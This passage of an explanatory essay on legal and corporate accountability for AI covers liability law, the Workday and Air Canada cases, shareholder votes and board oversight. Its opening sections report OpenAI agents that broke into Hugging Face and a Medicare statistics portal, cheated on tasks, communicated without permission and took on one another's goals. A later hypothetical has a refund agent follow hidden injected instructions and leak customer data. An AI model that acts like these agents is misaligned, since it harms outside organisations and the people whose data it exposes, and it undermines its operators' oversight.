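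Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or realise how much the communication mattered, although other staff had found the board eight days earlier. Pettit's argument about excuses fits this case well, because each person could say that he knew only part of what had happened, even though the company had most of the information by the end of June.

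The account of who knew what comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and spent six days at the company, but they mostly studied how the AI agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI conducted its investigation, and they did not see its report before publication. OpenAI could also remove private information from their findings, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where noted.

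OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" and blames both the models and its own precautions. The models cheated, persisted with hopeless tasks, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. The company had not applied its existing monitoring to the test, though it says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI reports that when it later repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold, which suggests that much depended on settings people had chosen. As OpenAI says, no human directed the attack, but people decided to run the test without those controls and to restart it after the trouble in early July.

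OpenAI has since started rewarding models for recognising an impossible task and stopping. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to search its records, and it found an earlier intrusion in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the intrusion from documents released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It took public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

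The AI agents at Hugging Face had been taking a hacking test, but this agent had a research task that any company might give an employee. Its instructions may not have covered breaking into websites, since few managers would think to mention it, and the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. An employee would normally have reported that the figures were not available.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that collects security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

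Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He called the breach accidental. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, when asked why nobody had contacted a minister, he said staff had thought of it as a technical matter and wanted to write to their technical counterparts.

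The break-in can fairly be called "accidental" if that means nobody at OpenAI intended it, but the delay was not accidental, because people decided to wait. They also had no clear duty to hurry. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that telling the victims of such breaches was at their discretion.

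The Medicare portal was one of several cases. OpenAI has confirmed that its AI agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it has told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's AI agents have also broken into other organisations' systems, but the company told the hearing that it had searched for similar cases in Australia and found none.

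On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid official review. One was to consider making companies report such incidents. The government released the recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. The public therefore still depends largely on OpenAI to explain why its AI agent broke in.

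## Who answers in law for a company's algorithmic decision?

A prosecutor who charged a company over a break-in by its AI agent would usually have to prove that the company meant to break in. Courts cannot observe a company's intent, so they rely on rules of attribution, which determine whose acts and knowledge count as the company's own. Judges developed these rules with employees in mind, and the rules work poorly when an algorithm causes harm that no employee knew about or wanted.

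### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

The rules are broadest when a victim wants compensation. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. If a mechanic leaves a wheel loose, the customer can sue the garage without showing that its owners did anything wrong.

American federal courts apply a similar rule to crimes. A company is guilty if an employee commits the offence within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts traditionally counted only the guilt of the few people who direct a company. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop charged more for washing powder than its poster advertised, because the branch manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that he was too junior for his fault to count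 as Tesco's, and the company escaped conviction. Since 2023, prosecutors of economic crimes in Britain have been able to rely on a senior manager's guilt instead.

Knowledge can also be spread among a company's employees. American banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. In the 1980s a Bank of New England customer repeatedly cashed several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more, and the bank filed no reports. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction in 1987, approving a jury instruction that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know. It was therefore enough if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew about the rule. On that approach, a company such as OpenAI could not excuse itself by showing that each employee had seen only part of what its AI agents were doing.

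Courts are less willing to find a company dishonest when no single employee was. In 2010 another appeals court held that a jury could not find that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims just by adding up what different employees knew.

Some statutes instead base a company's guilt on how it is run. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it organises its activities causes a death and falls far below what anyone could reasonably expect, provided that senior management played a substantial part. Prosecutors no longer need to find one guilty director first, a requirement that was the obstacle in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case. Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a court infer a company's intention from a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. A prosecutor could use sales targets and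 promotion rules as evidence of that culture.

### Intent without a person

American law forbids spoofing, which is placing orders on a financial market while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. A trader might bid for 10,000 contracts he does not want, wait for others to raise their prices, sell to them and cancel his bid. Both he and his employer have then committed an offence. If a bank trains a program to make money and the program learns the same trick without anyone at the bank knowing, a court may have no intention to attribute to the bank, even though the other traders have lost just as much.

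A court can judge an algorithmic decision by asking what the programmer intended. Singapore's Court of Appeal took this approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades that two companies' software had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the trader who profited must have known they were a mistake. The judges considered the state of mind of the trader's programmer from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set an extreme fallback price but did not know that anyone would trade at it by mistake, so the exchange lost. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules but is much less useful for one that learns, because its programmer may have had no view about the conduct in question.

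The law professor Mihailis Diamantis fears that companies will escape liability as they move decisions from employees to algorithms. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he borrows an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in his notebook and looks it up whenever he wants to go. They argued that the notebook serves as Otto's memory, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. Diamantis argues that a company's algorithms can likewise form part of its mind. A court could then sometimes treat the company as knowing what is on its servers and as intending what its automated systems decide.

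This fits List's view that the hardware of a group agent does not matter, but it has practical drawbacks. A company's servers hold more than anyone could read, and if the law treated the company as knowing all of it, the company would have a reason to delete records that might reveal a fault. A court would also need a way to tell what a program intends. Honest traders cancel orders too, so the judges in the spoofing case would have to find out whether the program placed its bids because it was going to cancel them. They could ask an expert to test a copy of the program in a market where cancelled bids don't affect prices. If the copy stopped placing those bids, that would be evidence of a strategy, though the bank could still deny that a strategy amounts to an intention.

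Diamantis's proposal in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) does not depend on a theory of minds. For purposes of liability, he would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls and benefits from it. The company would then answer for the algorithm's harm as if a human employee had caused it, so a retailer could not avoid liability just by replacing its clerks with software.

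It is easier to decide which company should answer for an algorithm by comparing it to an employee than to decide what the algorithm intended, but the comparison can point to two companies at once. The retailer writes the refund system's instructions and saves on wages, while the developer trains the model and collects the fees, so both could count as the system's employer. The rules for employees can also favor companies in one respect, because an employer can sometimes avoid paying damages by showing that the employee was pursuing his own business. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that a leading summary of American law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, which rules out that defense. However, a victim who sues over an instrument usually has to prove that its user was careless.

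In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a way to avoid most of the search for intention. The law would hold the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that a system intends the foreseeable results of what it does. Courts could apply this approach more easily, but the law would distinguish less between a bank that was careless about its trading program and one that wanted it to cheat.

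### The airline's chatbot

Intent matters less in ordinary claims for money. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

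Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its delegates or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It ruled in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything there, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

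The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind other courts, and it does not make companies liable for every chatbot mistake. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless, that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and that it had cost him money. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that could show it had tested its system thoroughly and corrected errors quickly might do better.

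Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new ground for suing. A defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame. A developer whose system behaved in a way nobody expected may therefore use much of the evidence it would have offered for the barred defence to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

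The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness, but only for certain kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective system can claim from its manufacturer even if the manufacturer took every care, and a deployer that substantially modifies a system can become its manufacturer in law. When technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one if the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

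Claimants can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial loss do not count by themselves. The directive would therefore help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program, but not an applicant denied a loan because of a faulty credit score. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

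### When a supplier's software does the sorting

Many companies rent the software that makes or shapes their decisions, so the supplier and the customer can each say the other is responsible. Derek Mobley, a black American over forty who has anxiety and depression, challenged this in 2023 by suing Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

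American laws against discrimination at work mainly bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because, according to Proskauer, he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. Mobley then argued that Workday was the employers' agent. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and in July 2024 Lin let him continue on that basis.

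Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional task of deciding whom to reject and whom to interview. She contrasted this with software that only applies an employer's own criteria. She saw no legal difference between giving the task to a program and giving it to a person, since otherwise an employer could avoid the law by buying software to do what an outside consultant could not lawfully do. She treated Workday itself as the delegate, so she did not have to decide whether an algorithm can be anyone's employee.

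At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a supplier that secretly built its software to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer who did not know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier were not liable either, nobody would be, and Lin thought Congress had included delegates in the definition to prevent that.

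Mobley has not shown that anything like this happened, and ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* notes that Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. The case now concerns disparate impact, where a practice disproportionately hurts a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if a tool advanced 30 per cent of younger applicants and 15 per cent of equally qualified older ones, the older applicants could challenge it without showing that a programmer was prejudiced.

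The case has grown since then. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join a collective claim. Workday had said that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that in June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. In September the plaintiffs asked her to let them represent much larger classes of applicants.

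Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions, that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences at 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that did not. If that is right, some plaintiffs may be blaming software for decisions people made. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

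### A score can be the decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar division of labour in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions that require safeguards. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score because the bank had made the decision, and the bank would be unable to explain it because the agency had done the calculation.

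The ruling makes it harder for a company to rely on a human signature at the end of an automated process, but it does not specify how strongly the decision must depend on the automated result. A bank that follows a score in 99 cases out of 100 clearly relies on it strongly, but one that follows it in 70 could more easily argue that it does not.

In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered how much explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check suggested that she might not pay. The court held that the credit company had to explain to her, in terms she could follow, how it had actually used her data to reach the result. A formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. This is close to the method of sending paired applications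 that Dowding and Taylor recommend. If the credit company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for deployers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many used for hiring and credit. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. They must also check that any input data they control suits the system's purpose. After a postponement, these duties apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027. Regulators can fine a deployer that ignores them, but the fine does not go to the people the system harmed. A victim would have to bring a claim under another law and use the breach as evidence.

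### A bill against hacking by AI agents

Proving intent is most difficult in hacking law. America's main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000. The law firm Dickinson Wright observes that the intent requirement is hard to apply to a company that did not know what its AI agent was doing.

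On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply existing hacking law to operators that knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could ask courts for injunctions.

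A court can apply the test for developers by judging their precautions, without having to find a guilty intention in the program. The test for operators is less clear. MeriTalk describes it as requiring the AI agent to be reckless, but a program can hardly ignore a risk in the way a careless driver does. Hawley instead placed the fault with users, writing in an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that they would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A court could apply that version much as it applies any other rule about carelessness.

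The bill is not law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it among lawmakers' proposals on 18 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the next Congress. Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI, so the bill would probably need substantial Republican support.

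### When directors pay

Directors who approve an AI system that turns out badly are rarely personally liable, because courts defer to honest business judgments. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the main exception comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after employees illegally paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have stopped the payments. William Allen, the judge who distinguished the two conceptions of a company, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting problems to the board. He also wrote that a claim that directors had failed to do this was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win with.

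Delaware's Supreme Court later said that directors are liable in such cases if they completely fail to set up any system of reporting or control, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides. Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, not just that they were careless.

A few claims have got past the first stage. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, the court allowed a case to continue in 2019 because the board allegedly had no committee, schedule or procedure for discussing food safety, although ice cream was all the company made. Boeing's directors settled a case over the crashes of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. But the Delaware courts dismissed claims about computer security against the directors of Marriott, where hackers took the records of hundreds of millions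 of guests, and SolarWinds, whose software other hackers used to break into its customers' networks. SolarWinds' full board had allegedly not discussed computer security for more than two years, but the judge thought this did not amount to bad faith.

These cases suggest that an insurer's board would be in a position a little like Blue Bell's if it had never asked for a report on the program behind most of its refusals. Its position would be worse if it had received evidence that the program was breaking the law and left it running. Courts have been much more reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks, so a claim over a lawful pricing program that merely loses money is unlikely to succeed.

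Even a successful *Caremark* claim does little for people harmed by an algorithm, because shareholders bring it on the company's behalf and the money goes to the company. Outsiders have to show that a director or executive personally broke some other law. Florida's attorney general is attempting something similar by suing both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### Who pays for a leak

Suppliers also use contracts to decide in advance who will bear a loss. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest developers of AI agents has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A supplier may refuse to guarantee that its system works, cap its liability at a year's fees, and require the customer to cover claims that outsiders bring against the supplier. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small retailer usually has to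 accept the supplier's standard terms or go without the system.

Suppose the retailer's refund system receives a complaint with instructions hidden in the text. The AI agent follows them and emails a stranger the names, addresses and order histories of 20,000 customers. Nobody at the retailer or the developer wanted this, and no employee saw it happen. The customers could consider several defendants:

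| Possible defendant | Ground for a claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger | Fraud or hacking | They may never find him |
| The retailer | Negligence, or breach of data-protection law | They may have to prove a loss, and the retailer may not be able to pay |
| The developer | Negligence, or breach of its own data-protection duties | They have no contract with it, and it will blame the retailer's settings |
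| The manager who installed the system | His own carelessness | He may owe them no personal duty and have little money |
| The directors | Personal wrongdoing | *Caremark* claims belong to the company |
| The AI agent | None | The law does not treat it as a person |

In Europe, the customers would most naturally sue the retailer, since it decides how and why to use the data. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that an organisation that makes those decisions must prove its security was adequate, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can be harm that deserves compensation. The developer is liable under the GDPR if it broke its own duties or departed from the retailer's lawful instructions. The new product liability rules probably would not help these customers, because the leak invaded their privacy but did not destroy their data.

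American customers would probably have a harder time. Federal courts require a concrete injury, and they disagree about whether a higher risk of future fraud is enough. California lets customers claim roughly $100 to $800 each without proving a loss, but only when poor security exposes certain sensitive details, such as medical information. Names and order histories would not qualify. Under AB 316, the retailer could not argue that the AI agent had acted on its own, though it could argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that the developer should have built the system to resist it. The Hawley-Murphy bill might not apply to the retailer, because its AI agent had permission to use the records it gave away.

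Say the customers nevertheless win 100 each, or 2 million in all, and the retailer owes its investigators another 300,000. The retailer has 1 million left after repaying its bank, which had first claim on its assets. Its contract with the developer limits the developer's liability to one year's fee, which is 60,000. Even if the developer pays that in full, there is only 1.06 million to meet debts of 2.3 million. If the customers and investigators share it in proportion to what they are owed, each customer gets about 46.

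The customers never signed the retailer's contract with the developer, so the limit in that contract does not bind them, and they can sue the developer for the rest. They would have to prove that the developer was at fault, and 54 each is too little to pay for a lawsuit unless thousands of them can sue together. If the customers won, the developer could demand the money back from the retailer under the contract, but by then the retailer would have no money left. The retailer's shareholders would lose their investment and owe the customers nothing more.

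## Who controls how a company uses AI?

The retailer's shareholders can lose their whole investment over a refund system they did not choose and have never seen. Other people had more say in it. Managers picked the system, a developer trained its model, employees dealt with the customers it upset, and directors could have asked about it at any meeting.

To control a system, someone has to know what it is doing and be able to change it. In most companies only the managers have much of both:

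| | What they can decide | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Who sits on the board, and a few large matters | Published reports | Little, unless they can win a vote |
| Board | Strategy, and who runs the company | What managers report, plus whatever else it asks for | Any use of AI in the company |
| Managers | Which system to use, and within what limits | Records, test results and complaints | Any system they run |
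| Employees | How to handle their own cases | What goes wrong from day to day | Their own part in the work |
| Developer | What the model does and what customers may use it for | How it trained the model, and often how customers use it | A customer's access |
| State | What the law requires | What companies must report and what investigators demand | Whatever a law or court order covers |

### Shareholders' proposals

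An American shareholder who dislikes how a company uses AI can try to put a proposal on the ballot for its annual meeting. Most proposals ask for a report or a change of policy, and the board can usually ignore the result. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Hong, 2025) covers proposals about child safety, discrimination, weapons, energy use and many other subjects. Fewer environmental and social proposals reached a vote in 2025, but the number about AI did not drop.

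Most shareholder proposals about AI go to a few technology companies. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that the number at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures for the first time in 2026. Average support fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. The proposal with the most support, at 18.4 per cent, asked Amazon to report on how AI and data centres would affect its climate targets. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for AI got 3.7 per cent.

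According to IPE, a news site for pension investors, Morningstar examined 15 shareholder proposals on AI at American companies from 2024 and 2025 and found average adjusted support of 30 per cent, against 16 per cent for other environmental and social proposals. The adjustment is meant to remove the effect of insiders' votes.

Those votes matter a great deal at Meta, whose founder controls 60.8 per cent of the total through shares that carry ten votes each. A 2026 proposal to give every share one vote got only 26.5 per cent. If the founder voted against it and everyone else took part, the other shareholders cast 39.2 per cent of the votes, and about two-thirds of those were in favour. The proportion was higher if some of them did not vote. The proposal would therefore have passed without the founder's votes. A proposal on how Meta sources its AI data got 10.2 per cent, which on the same assumptions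 is about a quarter of the other shareholders' votes, so it would almost certainly have failed even without the founder's.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support for equal votes at Alphabet would rise from 31 per cent to 96 per cent without the ten-vote shares. Outsiders have to rely on estimates because companies generally publish only totals. At Meta, a proposal to break the results down by type of share received 20.1 per cent support, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*.

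Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board on AI unless someone has identified a clear problem. That reluctance is reasonable, but outsiders often can't identify one, which is why so many shareholder proposals ask for a report.

It may also have become harder for shareholders to get proposals onto the ballot. A company that wants to leave a proposal off normally asks the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, whether they object. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the staff effectively withdrew from this process for 2026, and that shareholders submitted about 789 proposals, down from 951. Four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, compared with none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026.

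### Letting AI choose the votes

People who own shares through a fund usually leave the voting to its manager, who may have thousands of ballots to handle. Fund managers have long bought voting recommendations from proxy advisers, mainly ISS and its smaller rival, Glass Lewis. In January 2026 JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion of clients' money, replaced both firms with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. Torrenzano (2026) argues in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that JPMorgan may have taken over the advisers' role as gatekeeper.

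Wells Fargo also uses AI to guide its votes. EIN Presswire's *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* suggests that how such tools are built and calibrated could determine who wins a contested vote. Suppose a tool counts any mention of AI in a board committee's duties as proof of good oversight. It would then oppose requests for more information at every company whose documents include such a mention, and so help decide how much companies have to reveal about their algorithms. The savers whose money is at stake would not know the reason for these votes, and the fund manager might not notice it either.

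Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers, says they can use AI to help with proxy votes but should not let it replace human judgment. According to NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes*, he was speaking only for himself. He also said managers may sometimes decide not to vote.

So far, the established proxy advisers have kept much of their influence. *Staying Alive*, by Carter, Carlock and colleagues, found that when ISS recommended voting against management in 2026, shareholder opposition often matched or exceeded earlier levels. A fund can also let its investors decide how it votes. BlackRock began offering this to individual Americans in 2024, but Torrenzano says that only 8 per cent of its funds do so and that many individual shareholders never vote.

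### What directors and managers know

Unlike shareholders, the board can order the retailer's managers to switch the refund system off, or dismiss them if they refuse. But directors may not know enough to use that authority. Deloitte surveyed nearly 700 directors and executives in 56 countries for a report published in 2025. Two-thirds said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79 per cent in the previous survey, and 31 per cent said AI was not on the board's agenda, down from 45 per cent.

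Even a director with a computing degree would depend on what managers told her about the refund system. AI could make her less dependent on them if she had her own program to search the system's records, or more dependent if managers controlled the records and decided what to search for.

Suppose the system handles 50,000 claims a month and gets 1,500 of them wrong. The managers truthfully tell the board that it is 97 per cent accurate. But 900 of the mistakes are in claims from the 2,000 customers who write in poor English, so the system gets 45 per cent of their claims wrong and only 1.25 per cent of everyone else's. The managers can find this in an afternoon by searching the records, but the board will find out only if it thinks to ask, or if someone who doesn't report to those managers can search the records too.

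AI monitoring tends to help whoever controls the search. It lets managers see more of what goes on below them, but helps directors only if they have their own access. Managers can miss what their staff already know, as OpenAI's leaders did with the AI agents' message board.

### Employees who object

Employees are often the first to notice a fault, and they can complain, speak publicly, resign or refuse to help. One person's refusal seldom stops a project, but employees can force a company to change course if nearly all of them act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

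The employees had power because OpenAI could not easily replace them. They used it to reverse a decision by a board whose job was to restrain the company. Many also owned stakes that would have lost value if the company had collapsed, so they shared some of the investors' interests.

A public letter is a weaker tool because it cannot stop a training run. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, made public the employees' case about the speed of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

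Starting in January 2027, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require confidential reporting channels and protect staff of advanced AI developers who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law may give more protection to employees who know about a specific danger, but their warnings will still need to reach someone who can act on them.

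### Developers and their customers

A developer controls a customer's use of AI in three ways. It forbids some uses in its usage policy, changes how the model behaves through updates, and can refuse or withdraw access. Anthropic, for example, limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, including banks and large technology companies, so other companies could not use it even if their boards wanted to. It added another 150 organisations in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

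An update can change a product that customers have come to rely on. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT. Many users objected to losing one of them, GPT-4o, and their complaints led OpenAI to restore it for paying customers within days, though the decision remained OpenAI's.

Usage terms led to a much larger dispute in early 2026. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic went to court.

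Anthropic could withhold permission from the government, and the government could take its business elsewhere and pressure Anthropic's other customers. Few companies could put that kind of pressure on a supplier.

Critics of Anthropic's position can fairly ask why a private company should limit what an elected government may lawfully do. Defenders can reply that a supplier may choose what it sells, and that the law on surveillance and weapons was not written with AI systems in mind. Both arguments leave out the people whom the government might watch, who had no part in the negotiation.

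The American government has mostly regulated AI by asking companies to cooperate. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump requested a month's access to advanced models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft specified 90 days. Early access could reveal a danger in time, but it doesn't by itself give the government the power to block a model.

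### Companies built to restrain their owners

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to build restraint into their corporate structures. Each is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public harmed by the company, can sue directors for failing to strike that balance.

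OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a business that it controlled. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

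That committee has real formal authority. But almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the foundation was mostly supervising its own members. Such an overlap keeps the supervisors well informed but makes them somewhat less independent.

The failed dismissal of Altman tested the older structure, and Tallarita treated it as a warning in his 2023 article on the limits of corporate governance. He argued that a company's internal rules cannot reliably hold back the pressure for profit. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but investors controlled the money, employees had the skills, and both could leave. One failure doesn't prove that every such structure will fail. The directors explained their decision badly, and a board with a better case might have kept more of the staff. Still, the episode shows that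 a board's legal power to dismiss someone is of little use if using it would destroy the company.

Anthropic divides power differently. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, proposes five types of share:

| Share | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Class F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the other directors |
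| Class A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9 per cent in all |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

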